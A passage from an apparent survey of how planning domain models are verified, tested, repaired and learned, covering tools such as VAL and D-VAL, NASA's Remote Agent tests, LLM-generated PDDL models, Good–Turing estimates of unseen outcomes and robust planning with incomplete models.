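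The reply works less well for plans that retry, because causes with the same immediate outcome, such as a dropped connection and the switched-off server, may differ in how long they last. Thielscher separates accidents, which don't normally recur, from faults that persist. In his example, a robot that drops a block once assumes an accident and tries again, but after a second drop it concludes that it can't transport the block. "Copy until copied, then delete" treats every failure as an accident, so it depends on a difference that is hidden when the causes are merged.

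One cause can also affect several actions. The designer may leave "destroys the file" off the list for compress because it almost never happens. But if a failing disk can disrupt both copying and compressing, compress may destroy the file much more often just after a copy has failed, which is when the plan uses compress.

The designer also has to know which facts matter. If the server deletes files with dates more than a month old, the date on the file determines whether the copy survives, even though the goal doesn't mention it. To leave the date out safely, the designer must already know how the server works. McCarthy similarly noted that the conclusion that the rowing boat is usable is correct only if the agent has taken all the relevant facts into account.

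How much a model must include also depends on the goal, because a designer can safely omit less when the goal rules out a broader range of harm. If the goal is only to get a container from a ship to a gate, the designer can leave out the people walking along the quay, as long as they don't block the way. If the goal also requires that nobody gets hurt, the model has to include where those people are and every way the moving container might hurt them.

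## How is a domain model checked against the system it describes?

A designer who knows which facts matter to the goal still has to find out whether the model describes them correctly. Some tools check a plan against a domain model, and others check a domain model against a formal requirement or another domain model. None of these tools examines the machine itself, so to find out whether copying a file has only the listed outcomes, the designer must also compare the model with the machine.

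Engineers use "verification" for a check against a formal specification and "validation" for a check against the system itself. Tool names don't always follow this distinction.

### Checking a plan against a model

*VAL*, from King's College London, is an "automatic validation tool" for plans written in PDDL, the usual language for domain models. The user supplies a domain model, a start state, a goal, and a plan. VAL checks that each action's preconditions hold when the plan reaches it and that the goal holds at the end. This helps guard against bugs in the planner.

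If a precondition fails, VAL reports how the state would have to differ for the action to be possible. In one example, Bob wants to review a book, which he must have open in front of him unless it isn't worth reading. Bob has the book, but it is closed, so VAL suggests changing the state so that the book is either open or not worth reading. Either change would satisfy the precondition, but VAL has no information about which one Bob could make.

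VAL can also account for exogenous events if the designer has included them in the model. For example, a bath floods the floor if the tap is still running when the water reaches the top. VAL rejects a plan that leaves the tap on and later needs a dry floor if the model includes the flood, but accepts the same plan if the model omits it.

### Checking a model against a requirement

A model checker is a program that explores the states a model can reach, looking for a counterexample, which is a sequence of actions that violates a stated property. Shrinah and Eder (2018) point out in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* that many counterexamples are sequences no planner would return.

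In a model of cave diving, a diver can carry up to four oxygen tanks and uses one for each swim and each photograph. The safety property is that the diver never ends up underwater, away from the entrance, without a full tank within reach. The goal is to photograph a certain location and return to the surface. An ordinary check finds a fatal sequence in which the diver prepares one tank, enters the water and swims to the location. But this sequence doesn't reach the goal, so a correct planner would never offer it as a plan. A designer who changes the model to remove the sequence may block useful plans or introduce new errors.

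Shrinah and Eder therefore count a counterexample as valid only if it reaches the goal from the given start state, violates the property, and contains no shorter sequence that also reaches the goal. To search for valid counterexamples with a model checker, they make two changes:

1. They ask for a sequence that both violates the property and reaches the goal.
2. They block all further actions once the goal holds. Without this change, the model checker Spin returned a diver who took the photograph, surfaced safely, and then went back in and drowned.

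With both changes, an exhaustive search found no counterexample, so in this model every plan for that goal keeps the diver alive. (The changes don't rule out a pointless and dangerous detour before the goal, so the search can still return some counterexamples that the definition excludes. This error is on the safe side.)

The result covers one start state and one goal, and it assumes a planner that doesn't add unnecessary actions. If a current carries the diver somewhere unexpected, the agent has to make a new plan from a state the check may not have covered.

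### Checking a model against another model

Designers often rewrite a model to make planning faster, and they need to know whether the new version still does the same job. Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021), in *D-VAL*, call two models functionally equivalent if they can solve the same problems, whatever objects those problems contain. Their tool, also called D-VAL, tries to prove this in two steps. A planner first looks for redundant actions, meaning those that a sequence of other actions could replace, and removes them. A constraint solver then searches for a way to match the predicates of one model with those of the other, so that each remaining action has an exact counterpart. (A predicate is a template for facts, such as "this package is at this place".)

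One test of D-VAL used the Mystery model from a planning competition. Mystery is a transport model with disguised names, in which loading a vehicle is called "overcome" and moving it is called "feast". After some editing to fit the tool's input format, D-VAL proved the model equivalent to the undisguised version.

Shrinah and colleagues also altered 13 competition models to produce 75 pairs. D-VAL finished checking each pair in less than 43 seconds, and some of its answers surprised the researchers. For example, deleting an action from a model of a hiking trip made no difference because three other actions, taken in sequence, had the same effect.

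D-VAL can't always prove that two models differ. If a model has several actions with the same effects, the tool may find no match and still be unable to determine whether the models differ, as happened with altered versions of four of the competition models. It also requires both models to have the same number of predicates and covers only actions with a single outcome.

A safety result proved for one model may not hold for another, even if the two have been proved equivalent. A single action in one model may correspond to three in the other that end in the same state but pass through a dangerous state the single action skips.

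### Omissions that both documents share

Suppose nobody working on the disk model thinks of truncated copies. The designer writes a requirement that the file must always exist on the disk or the server, and a model checker confirms that the plan never violates it. A colleague then writes another model from the same manual, and an equivalence checker confirms that the two models match. Both results are correct, but the agent can still lose the file if a copy is truncated.

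Searching more thoroughly doesn't reveal the omission, because the tools examine only the executions that the models generate. The designer might notice it if one of the documents mentioned it. For instance, if the requirements included comparing the contents of the two files before deleting one, the designer would notice that the model has no fact for the result. A second author therefore helps mainly if they think of things the first author didn't.

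The same limit applies to broader definitions of a good model. McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati (2017), in *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning*, define five attributes:

| Attribute | What it means | How the disk model could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | There is some interpretation under which everything in the model is true | Delete needs *present* to be both true and false |
| Accuracy | Everything in the model is true of the application as the requirements describe it | The requirements say that copy removes the original, but the model keeps it |
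| Completeness | Every plan the model allows is acceptable, and the model allows every acceptable plan | The requirements permit compression, but the model has no compress action |
| Adequacy | The modelling language can express what the requirements need | The requirements set a deadline, but the language can't represent time |
| Operationality | A particular planner finds an acceptable plan within limits on time and memory | The planner runs out of memory |

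Operationality depends on the planner as well as the model, and adequacy is a property of the language. "Completeness" here is judged by comparing the model's plans with those that the requirements accept, so a complete model need not list every outcome that can occur in the world. If the requirements omit truncated copies, the model can have all five attributes and still omit them.

Many designers don't use even the tools that exist. McCluskey and colleagues report that most teams in a 2016 competition for building planning models used nothing more specialised than a text editor, and that some didn't know other tools were available.

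### Testing the Remote Agent's planner

In 1999, the Remote Agent became the first AI agent to control a NASA spacecraft, Deep Space 1. Its planner ran on board and scheduled engine firings, turns and photographs of asteroids for navigation. Nobody would review a plan before the spacecraft carried it out, so the team had to find the planner's errors on the ground. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how they did it.

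The planner's inputs included the goals, the state of the spacecraft, the starting time of the plan, and the time needed for each turn, with billions of possible combinations. The testers described these inputs with 20 parameters and picked a few values for each parameter, usually extremes or values where they expected the planner's behaviour to change. These values could still be combined in more than a billion ways.

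The testers reduced the number of cases with all-pairs testing, which chooses cases so that, for any two parameters, each pair of values occurs together at least once. That number grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so a few hundred cases can cover a system with 80 parameters. After excluding combinations that the mission's rules made impossible, the testers needed 126 cases.

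All-pairs failures are hard to diagnose, because each case differs from normal operation in many ways at once. The testers therefore added 119 "all-values" cases, each of which changed just one parameter from an input known to produce a valid plan. If one of these cases failed, they knew which parameter was responsible. Another 22 cases tested the planner's connections to other software. (These numbers add up to 267, although Smith and colleagues give the total as 289.)

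The testers used two programs to check the results. One checked whether the planner had produced a plan within the time limit. The other checked the plan against a list of requirements written in formal logic. Spacecraft engineers had reviewed an English version of the list. The testers needed this separate list because they saw "little point in validating the model against itself". The second program also checked plans against the model's own constraints, but only to make sure that the planner obeyed them.

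Of the 193 bugs Smith and colleagues report, the all-values cases found 104 and the all-pairs cases another 25. The remaining 64 came from the interface tests or turned up by chance during development. The two systematic sets together found 88% of the bugs that led to a wrong plan or no plan, but only about half of those in the interfaces and the planning engine.

All-pairs testing missed a bug that depended on three quantities at once: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next navigation window, and the length of the turn towards the first asteroid. The testers found it by luck. Testing every combination of three values would take more cases, and the testers didn't know how many bugs of this kind were left.

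The team also concentrated on variations of the two sets of goals it expected to use. Late in the project, the main plan shrank from six days to two, which left less slack between activities and caused new failures to find a plan in time. Once the final goals were fixed, the team identified 25 start times at which the shape of the plan would change and ran 88 more cases around them. These cases revealed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail at only 0.5% of possible start times.

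Computers did most of the testing, but human work still took most of the time. In a full round of 5.6 working weeks, running the cases took about half a day. The testers spent three weeks updating and debugging the cases and tools, largely because the model and its interfaces kept changing, and another week and a half reviewing the results.

The planner worked without a fault during the flight, although the component that carried out its plans deadlocked. But Smith and colleagues had no objective measure of how much of the model their tests covered, and they thought there were probably gaps. Their requirements might also have been incomplete.

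These tests were also limited to checking whether plans met the requirements, with simulators standing in for the navigation and attitude-control software. They didn't check whether switching on the real engine or camera had the effects described in the model. For that, the team relied on the spacecraft engineers' knowledge.

### Testing the actions themselves

To test a model against a system, someone has to carry out the actions and look at what happens. McCluskey and colleagues suggest a way to check each action with particular objects filled in: translate its preconditions and effects into facts about the application, then ask whether the action is possible when the preconditions hold and whether it produces the effects. With several outcomes per action, the test becomes whether each real result is on the list. A designer could proceed like this:

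1. Choose an action that the policy uses and a varied set of conditions in which to try it. Include conditions that the model has no facts for.
2. Set up each condition on a test machine, and run the action.
3. Record what happened using a more reliable check than the agent's own. For a copied file, this means comparing the full contents, not just looking for the right name.
4. Compare the result with the listed outcomes. Note any result that isn't listed, any change that the model's facts can't express, and any listed outcome that never occurs.
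5. Repeat each mismatch to see whether it persists, and repair the model.
6. Make a new plan from the repaired model, and run the earlier tests again.

Looking for listed outcomes that never occur is especially important for a plan that retries, such as "copy until copied, then delete".

All-pairs testing can help with the first step. Suppose the designer wants to test copy with a small or large file, a steady or failing connection, the file open or closed in another program, and three states of the server. There are 24 combinations, but six cases cover all the pairs:

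| Server | File | Connection | In another program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Small | Steady | Closed |
| Empty | Large | Fails midway | Open |
| Nearly full | Small | Steady | Open |
| Nearly full | Large | Fails midway | Closed |
| Holds an old version | Small | Fails midway | Closed |
| Holds an old version | Large | Steady | Open |

The second and fourth cases are likely to reveal truncated copies, if the machine produces them. But if the server damages a file only when the transfer is large, it fails midway, and an old version is already there, the tests would miss the fault, because none of the six cases combines all three conditions. The Remote Agent's testers missed the engine bug in much the same way.

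The designer can save effort by testing only what the guarantee depends on. The plan "Copy; if copied then delete, else compress" uses compress only after a failed copy, so the designer can test compress under that condition. A test on a healthy, idle disk would miss a fault that disrupts both copying and compressing.

This kind of testing can find omitted outcomes that comparing documents cannot, but only if they occur under the chosen conditions. An outcome that occurs once in a thousand copies will probably not appear in a hundred tests. Some actions are also too expensive or dangerous to try repeatedly. A simulator is a poor substitute because it is another model, whose developers may have overlooked the same outcome.

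### Repairing the model

Researchers have automated part of model repair. *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, 2025) defines model repair as changing a given model so that it satisfies a set of constraints. Repair usually starts from a model that can already solve some problems, whereas model acquisition may start from nothing. The survey describes four levels of model maturity, and even a model at the highest level, "proven", may need repair. A proven model meets the requirements of its application and is ready for use, but it has not necessarily been proved to match the world.

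The constraints can come directly from testing. A designer may require the repaired model to accept a plan that worked in the environment and reject one that failed there. Bercher and colleagues also suggest more general constraints, such as that a truck can never be in two places at once, but they knew of no method that repairs a model to satisfy this one.

Some repairs need more than a change to an action's preconditions or effects. Suppose the agent deletes the original file in one test but fails in another because the file is locked, and the model's four facts have the same values before both attempts. If each action has a single outcome, any preconditions and effects that use only those facts will predict the same result in both tests. The designer therefore has to add a new fact or a second outcome.

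In other cases there are too many possible repairs. If an action fails once, a repair program could add as a precondition anything that was false at the time, even if it had nothing to do with the failure. Bercher and colleagues call the choice between repairs that satisfy the same constraints an important and under-researched question.

A domain model can pass all its tests and still contain errors, as many did in an experiment by Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), reported in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*. They used 12 competition models into which earlier researchers had introduced errors by adding or removing preconditions and effects. Each model came with plans that should work and plans that should fail at a particular step. An existing program looks for the smallest repair that satisfies all these tests, so its repaired models pass by design. On average,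 it made only 41% of the corrections needed to restore the original model, and 31% of its changes were wrong.

### Models that language models write

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tested whether language models could choose better repairs, since they can use the names of actions and facts as clues. They scored each repair by its F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a repair omits needed corrections or adds wrong ones. The smallest-repair program scored 0.49. The best language model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87 when given the faulty domain model without the test plans.

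Progress has been fast. GPT-4o scored 0.46 in a 2025 study by the same researchers. In the new experiment, the best model released in 2025 scored 0.53 at its default settings, and the best released in 2026 scored 0.85.

The repairs that looked most like the original still failed some of the tests. GLM 5.2's best-scoring repairs passed 82% of them on average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's passed 92% when it could see the test plans and reason for longer. In both settings, the pass rate on one domain model, Thoughtful, was only 6%. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest combining the two approaches by having a language model propose plausible repairs and a conventional program make sure that they pass. They also warn that the competition models are public, so the language models may have memorized some of the answers.

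Other researchers ask language models to write the whole domain model. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave their system short descriptions of ten competition domains. The system writes a model for each domain, checks each action for errors, and revises the model if planners can't solve a sample problem with it. The researchers then tested each finished model on ten new problems. When the system used DeepSeek-v4-flash, planners found plans for 95% of these problems, compared with 53% when the same language model wrote the domain model in one attempt. With GPT-5-mini, the figures were 93% and 71%. In Barman, the hardest domain, the system's models let planners solve only 47% of the problems with DeepSeek-v4-flash and 33% with GPT-5-mini.

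Solvability is a weak test of whether a model is right, because some errors make problems easier to solve. If a model doesn't require free space for compress, a planner can return plans for problems that have no solution on a real disk. Liu and colleagues also compared their models with the reference versions and found that their models contained 97% to 99% of the correct preconditions and effects. That measure doesn't count false ones that the language model added.

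Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, used a stricter test. They generated plans from the reference model and checked them in the new model with VAL, then checked the new model's plans in the reference model the same way. A model that leaves out a precondition does badly in the second comparison because it allows plans that are invalid in the reference model.

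They ran this test 20 times on each of eight domains, including some they designed themselves so that the domains couldn't have been in the language models' training data. GPT-5-mini's average score was 54% without feedback and up to 72% with it. The feedback listed known plans that failed in GPT-5-mini's domain model, or necessary actions that were missing from the plans its domain model produced. With both kinds of feedback, and with the program searching for the most useful messages, GPT-5-mini got a perfect score at least once in every domain, but in only 34 of the 160 runs overall. Larger language models may well do better.

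All three experiments used reference models in which every action has exactly one result, so they didn't test whether a language model can list the different ways an action might turn out. They also treated the reference models as correct. If a language model added a real precondition that the reference lacked, some of the reference plans could fail in the domain model it produced, which would lower its score in the test by Oswald and colleagues.

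## What can past executions reveal about unlisted outcomes?

A short series of tests can miss rare outcomes, but a machine in use for a year may have logged many thousands of copies. A designer can learn a domain model from these logs. The logs can also help the designer estimate how likely the agent is to meet an outcome that isn't in them, though this is harder.

### Learning from plans that worked

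Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, consider an agent that has no domain model and can't afford a failed action, such as a team of tiny robots delivering a drug inside a patient. The agent can't experiment. It has only trajectories, which are records of earlier successful plans with the full state before and after each action. Stern and Juba build a model from them using two rules:

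1. An action's preconditions are all the facts that held every time someone took it.
2. Its effects are all the changes that it made at least once.

The model leaves out any action that doesn't appear in the records.

In one example, a truck drives from A to B, picks up a package, drives to C and unloads it. The package was at B during the first drive, so the learned model allows driving from A to B only when the package is at B. This condition is too strict, but a second trajectory in which the truck makes the same drive with the package elsewhere removes it.

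Extra preconditions can keep the agent from finding a plan, but they also make the plans it finds reliable. An action's real preconditions hold whenever it works, so the first rule keeps all of them, and every action the learned model allows is also possible in the real world. The second rule may miss an effect if an action makes a fact true but the fact was already true every time someone took the action, because the records then show no change. In that case, the first rule makes the fact a precondition. The agent then takes the action only when the fact is already true, so the missing effect makes no difference.

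Learning a model from past executions partly addresses McCarthy's problem that the list of conditions for an action is endless. If the disk's logs record whether each file was locked, and people only ever deleted unlocked files, the learned model will require a file to be unlocked before it can be deleted, even if nobody thought of locks as an obstacle. The model can't include locks if the logs don't record them.

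Plans are safe after a single trajectory, and further trajectories let the agent solve more problems. Suppose that the recorded problems and the new ones come independently from the same probability distribution. Stern and Juba prove that this number of trajectories, *m*, is enough:

> *m* ≥ (2 ln *d* × |*A*| / ε) × (|*X*| + log₂(2|*A*| / δ))

Here |*A*| is the number of actions, |*X*| is the number of state variables, and *d* is the largest number of values a variable can have. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent will then find a plan for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the solvable problems. For three actions and four yes-or-no variables, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 454 trajectories. For 50 actions and 100 variables, it is about 77,000.

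If the new problems come from a different distribution, the agent may often find no plan, but the plans it finds still work. Safety depends on other assumptions: the records contain no errors, they include every fact that matters, and each action always has the same result in the same state. Copy violates the last assumption because it can succeed or fail in the same state. If copy succeeded in every recorded run, the learned model has no outcome for a failed copy, and the planner can return a plan that doesn't allow for one. Keeping only the successful runs makes this more likely, because it discards the runs where copy failed.

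### Keeping every model that fits

Many models may fit the same records. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) gives a method that keeps track of all of them. The method also learns from failed attempts, in which an agent tried an action that wasn't possible.

Suppose the log has one entry for compress. Before it ran, the disk was full and a remote copy existed. Afterwards, the disk had room and the remote copy still existed. Compress may work only when there is a remote copy, or it may work without one. It might even create a remote copy, which this entry wouldn't show because one already existed. Each possibility gives a different model, and further entries rule some of them out.

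Aineto and Scala extract two models from the set. The "sound" model allows a transition (a state, an action and the resulting state) only if every model in the set allows it. This is the cautious model that Stern and Juba's rules produce, and its plans work in the world. The "complete" model allows a transition if at least one model in the set does. Its plans may fail, but if it has no plan for a problem, no plan exists.

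The complete model becomes nondeterministic because the models in the set predict different results. In a state with no remote copy, one model predicts that compress will not create one, and another predicts that it will. The complete model has to allow both outcomes, although the real action has only one.

These outcomes represent uncertainty about what the action does, rather than chance. If compress doesn't create a remote copy the first time, it never will, but an ordinary FOND model would allow either outcome on every use. *Planning with Uncertain Action Models* (Percassi, Saetti and Scala, 2026) studies planning in which using an action once removes this uncertainty for later uses. It shows how to translate such problems efficiently into FOND planning, and even into planning where each action has a single result.

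Aineto and Scala tested the two models on four competition domains. The complete model generally classified transitions more accurately after a few records, but the sound model was often more accurate after more records.

Their method can also reveal that its assumptions are wrong. If the log contains a copy that succeeded and a copy that did nothing, both from the same recorded state, no deterministic model fits and the set of possible models becomes empty. The designer learns only after both outcomes have occurred that either the log contains errors or the real system isn't among the models the method considers.

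### Learning actions with several outcomes

When an action always has the same result, one record can rule out an effect. For example, if copy ran and the original was still there afterwards, copy doesn't remove the original. When results vary, copy might still remove the original the next time it runs. Juba and Stern (2022) therefore give up strict safety in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*. Their algorithm, SAM+, instead gives each possible change a range of probabilities.

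If a change has never occurred in *n* trials, the range for its probability starts at zero. To find the upper end, suppose the change has probability *p* in each trial. The chance of not seeing it in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−*pn*). If *p* is more than about 3/*n*, this chance is below 5%, because ln 20 is about 3. So 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the probability. For example, if 1,000 copies all left the original in place, the upper bound on the probability that a copy removes the original is 0.003.

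This bound covers one change by one action. To be 95% confident in the whole model, SAM+ divides the allowed 5% chance of error among all the actions and all the ways a fact can change. The disk model has three actions and four facts that can each become true or false, which makes 24 cases. The bound for each case rises to about 6.2/*n*.

Juba and Stern also prove that, with enough trajectories, policies from the learned model succeed almost as often as the policies in the log. For the disk model, with two-step plans, a loss of at most 0.1 in the success rate and δ = 0.05, the proof guarantees this with nearly a trillion trajectories, though far fewer may be enough.

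SAM+ assumes that the facts an action affects change independently of each other, which is often wrong. Suppose copy actually moves the file, and succeeds 90% of the time. Then *present* becomes false exactly when *copied* becomes true. A model that treats these changes as independent predicts that the file vanishes from both places in 9% of runs. *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) avoids this assumption. In its models, each action has a small number of possible outcomes, and each outcome can change any number of facts, as in a FOND model. The paper guarantees that the learned model permits an action only in states where the model describes that action accurately.

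### Estimating the chance of something new

The 3/*n* bound applies to a single outcome named in advance, not to all unseen outcomes together. Suppose an action has a million equally likely outcomes. A thousand trials reveal at most a thousand of them. Each remaining outcome has a probability of one in a million, far below 3/*n*, but the next trial has at least a 99.9% chance of producing one of them. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) also distinguishes the probability of each unseen outcome from their total probability.

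The usual estimate of the total comes from Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of outcome types seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. Suppose a designer checks 1,000 copies and finds these results:

| Result | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Complete copy | 962 |
| Nothing happened | 23 |
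| Truncated copy | 12 |
| Copy under the wrong name | 1 |
| Copy that nobody has permission to open | 1 |
| Original removed, then the transfer failed | 1 |

Three types occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next copy produces a new type is 3/1,000, or 0.003. If the agent makes 200 independent copies, the chance of at least one new type is 1 − 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 45%. Without independence, the chance could be as high as 200 × 0.003, or 60%. The agent may well meet an outcome missing from a model built from this log, even though the log is long and the designer included every result in it.

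*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why the Good–Turing estimate works. If we remove one trial from the log and treat it as a new trial, its result is new if it appears nowhere else in the log, which means its type occurred exactly once. The estimate is the fraction of results that are new when we do this with each trial in turn.

A single estimate can be far off. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error for *n* trials between 0.6080/*n* and 0.6179/*n*. For 1,000 trials, that means a typical error of about 0.025, eight times the estimate for copy. Most distributions give smaller errors, but the designer doesn't know which distribution the machine has. If no type occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, even though rarer types may exist. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for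 occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator is consistent for every distribution when we measure error relative to the true value.

The estimate also depends on what the designer counts as a type of outcome. If the log records only whether a file with the right name exists, truncated copies count as successes and the estimate leaves them out. If it records the exact duration of each transfer, almost every copy is a new type and the estimate is close to 1. The designer has to choose types that matter to the goal, which is the same problem as choosing which facts to include in the model.

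New kinds of failure are only some of the new types of outcome, so the chance of a new type is at least as high as the chance of a new kind of failure. *STADS* (2018) applies this to software testing. If no test has found an error, the Good–Turing estimate serves as an upper bound on the chance that the next test will. The bound can be very loose when a single test reveals many new things. In an example from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), the hundredth run of a program reaches about a thousand new pieces of code, and the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is too large to be a probability. They count the runs that contain a piece of code seen only once, rather than the pieces themselves, and get 0.03.

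### When the log is a poor guide

Real trials are rarely independent. A server fault that lasts an hour may spoil 40 copies in the same way, so a rare type appears 40 times in the log and adds nothing to the Good–Turing estimate. Pananjady and colleagues analyse the extreme case of a process that usually repeats its last result and otherwise picks at random from a huge set. If it makes a new pick 1% of the time, the estimate averages at most 0.01, while the true chance of a new type is at least 0.75. A longer log doesn't help if the set of possible results is larger still.

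When nearby trials are dependent, one remedy is to ignore a trial's neighbours when checking whether its result occurs elsewhere in the log. The error then depends on the number of trials divided by how long past conditions continue to affect the process. If the server's condition persists for about 50 copies, a log of 1,000 copies provides roughly as much information as 20 independent ones.

The agent may also act in situations that the log doesn't cover, such as compressing a file just after a copy has failed. Stern and Juba's cautious preconditions forbid actions in unfamiliar states, but only if the recorded facts distinguish those states from familiar ones.

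Software testers have a related problem with tools that use the results of earlier tests to choose new ones. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk for these tools, because the chance of hitting a particular error rises as the tool adapts. An engineer who relies on the estimate may stop testing orders of magnitude too early. Risk estimates based on an agent's logs could be misleading in the same way if the agent changes its policy as it learns.

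Past frequencies are even less useful against an attacker. Suppose the copy action destroys a file only if its name contains a certain string, and by chance this is true of one in ten million copies. Anyone who knows about the fault can give a file a name containing that string and make the loss certain. A strong plan works even if an adversary chooses among the listed outcomes, but it can fail if the adversary can cause an unlisted one, however low that outcome's estimated probability.

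Some systems need failure rates so low that nobody can run enough trials to confirm them, even under ideal conditions. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of such software. They reach the same conclusion for fault-tolerant software, which relies on separately programmed versions failing independently. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that their work on the subject began with requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand machines running in parallel would still need 342 years. If engineers fix an error, the count arguably has to start again, because the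 earlier hours tested different software.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) observes that requirements for ultrahigh dependability often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

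Testing can sometimes show that an action meets a less demanding target. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. To show that a copy action fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a designer needs about 30,000 copies without a failure. A script that takes ten seconds per copy can make them in three and a half days. A robot that takes ten minutes to move a container would need about seven months for the same number of moves.

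## How can a plan allow for gaps that the designer suspects?

A designer who can't run tens of thousands of trials may still have a good idea of where the domain model is likely to be wrong. For example, the manual for a copy command may leave out what happens to the original file. If the designer writes such doubts into the model, a planner can look for a plan that works whether or not they are justified.

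### Marking possible preconditions and effects

*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) lets the designer mark *possible* preconditions and effects alongside the known ones. In one example, a robot picks up light and heavy balls with a gripper that may have an internal fault. A faulty gripper can lift only light balls, so the designer marks "the ball is light" as a possible precondition for picking it up.

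Each mark is either true or false of the real system, so *K* marks give 2ᴷ candidate models. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the candidates in which it reaches the goal. If the designer has no view on how likely each mark is to be true, each gets a probability of one half, and robustness is the share of candidates in which the plan works.

A mark stands for a question whose answer stays the same from one attempt to the next, as with the uncertainty in Aineto and Scala's complete model. If the gripper is faulty, every attempt to lift a heavy ball fails, so trying again is pointless.

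In the disk example, suppose that copying always produces a complete remote copy, that another program has locked the file, and that the disk is busy. The designer has three doubts:

- Delete may need an unlocked file.
- Copy may remove the original, which would also free the disk.
- Compress may need an idle disk.

The three doubts, each of which may or may not hold, give eight candidate models. A plan's robustness is the fraction of these in which it works. "Copy, delete" works only if copy leaves the original in place, which delete needs in order to run, and if delete works on a locked file. Both conditions hold in two candidates, so the plan's robustness is 0.25. "Compress" depends on only one of the doubts and works in four candidates, so its robustness is 0.5.

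Weighting the doubts by probability can reverse the ranking of the plans. If the designer gives the three doubts probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.5, and treats them as independent, "copy, delete" scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, and "compress" still scores 0.5.

The scores also depend on what happens when the agent tries an action that can't run. In the count above, one such action makes the whole plan fail. Nguyen and colleagues assume instead that it leaves the state unchanged and the agent carries on with the plan. This makes a large difference:

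| Plan | An impossible action ends the plan | An impossible action changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, delete | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Compress | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Copy, delete, compress | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

If copy removes the original, the agent has already reached the goal when it tries to delete, so the failed deletion is harmless under the lenient rule. The longer plan, which uses compress as a backup, never works under the strict rule because compress can't run if delete has removed the file. Under the lenient rule, the plan fails only if copy leaves the original in place and neither delete nor compress can run.

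Nguyen and colleagues chose the lenient rule so that extra actions could make a plan more robust. But the rule assumes that a failed action is harmless, which is false if, for example, trying to compress a file on a busy disk corrupts the file. In that case, adding the action as a backup can do harm.

### Finding a robust plan

With 20 marks there are more than a million candidates, so a planner can't easily try a plan in each one. It can instead build a logical formula that is true in exactly the candidates where the plan works, then add up the probabilities of those candidates. This is called weighted model counting, and it can take exponential time.

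Finding a robust plan is harder than scoring one. Nguyen and colleagues translate the task into a kind of planning that other researchers had already studied. For each mark, they add a hidden fact, such as "delete needs an unlocked file", whose truth is fixed from the start but unknown to the agent. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out without observing anything and that reaches the goal with at least a required probability. In the translated model, an action with *k* marks has 2ᵏ versions of its effects, one for each combination of true and false hidden facts.

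They tested this on a delivery problem in which robots load heavy containers onto trucks. There is a probability of 0.7 that a given manufacturer's robots can't lift the containers. A second robot from the same manufacturer doesn't help, but using robots from *k* manufacturers raises the chance of success to 1 − 0.7ᵏ. With one manufacturer, no plan can score more than 0.3. With five, the planner found a plan that scored at least 0.8, but it had 66 actions, compared with 48 for a plan that scored at least 0.3.

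That search took about nine minutes, although five marks give only 32 candidates. In a similar problem with satellites, the planner found no plan with a robustness of 0.7 within 15 minutes, even though one existed. When Nguyen and colleagues randomly added marks to standard planning problems, the planner often had difficulty reaching the required robustness because there were fewer ways to add a useful backup.

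*Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) describes a planner, DeFault, that avoids much of the counting by tracking *diagnoses*, the minimal sets of marks that would together make a plan fail. Under the strict rule, "copy, delete" has two diagnoses of one mark each: delete needs an unlocked file, or copy removes the original. "Compress" has only one diagnosis. Some diagnoses contain two marks because neither alone would make the plan fail, as when one action might remove a fact that a later action might need.

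DeFault prefers plans with fewer diagnoses. It compares single-mark diagnoses first because these usually rule out the most candidates. Weber and Bryce tested it on problems with up to ten thousand marks. The version that considered only single-mark diagnoses solved 1,075 problems, slightly more than the 1,005 solved by the version that counted candidates exactly. A version that ignored the marks solved 1,751, but its plans were usually less robust than those of the single-mark version, which found the more robust plan 629 times and the less robust one 155 times.

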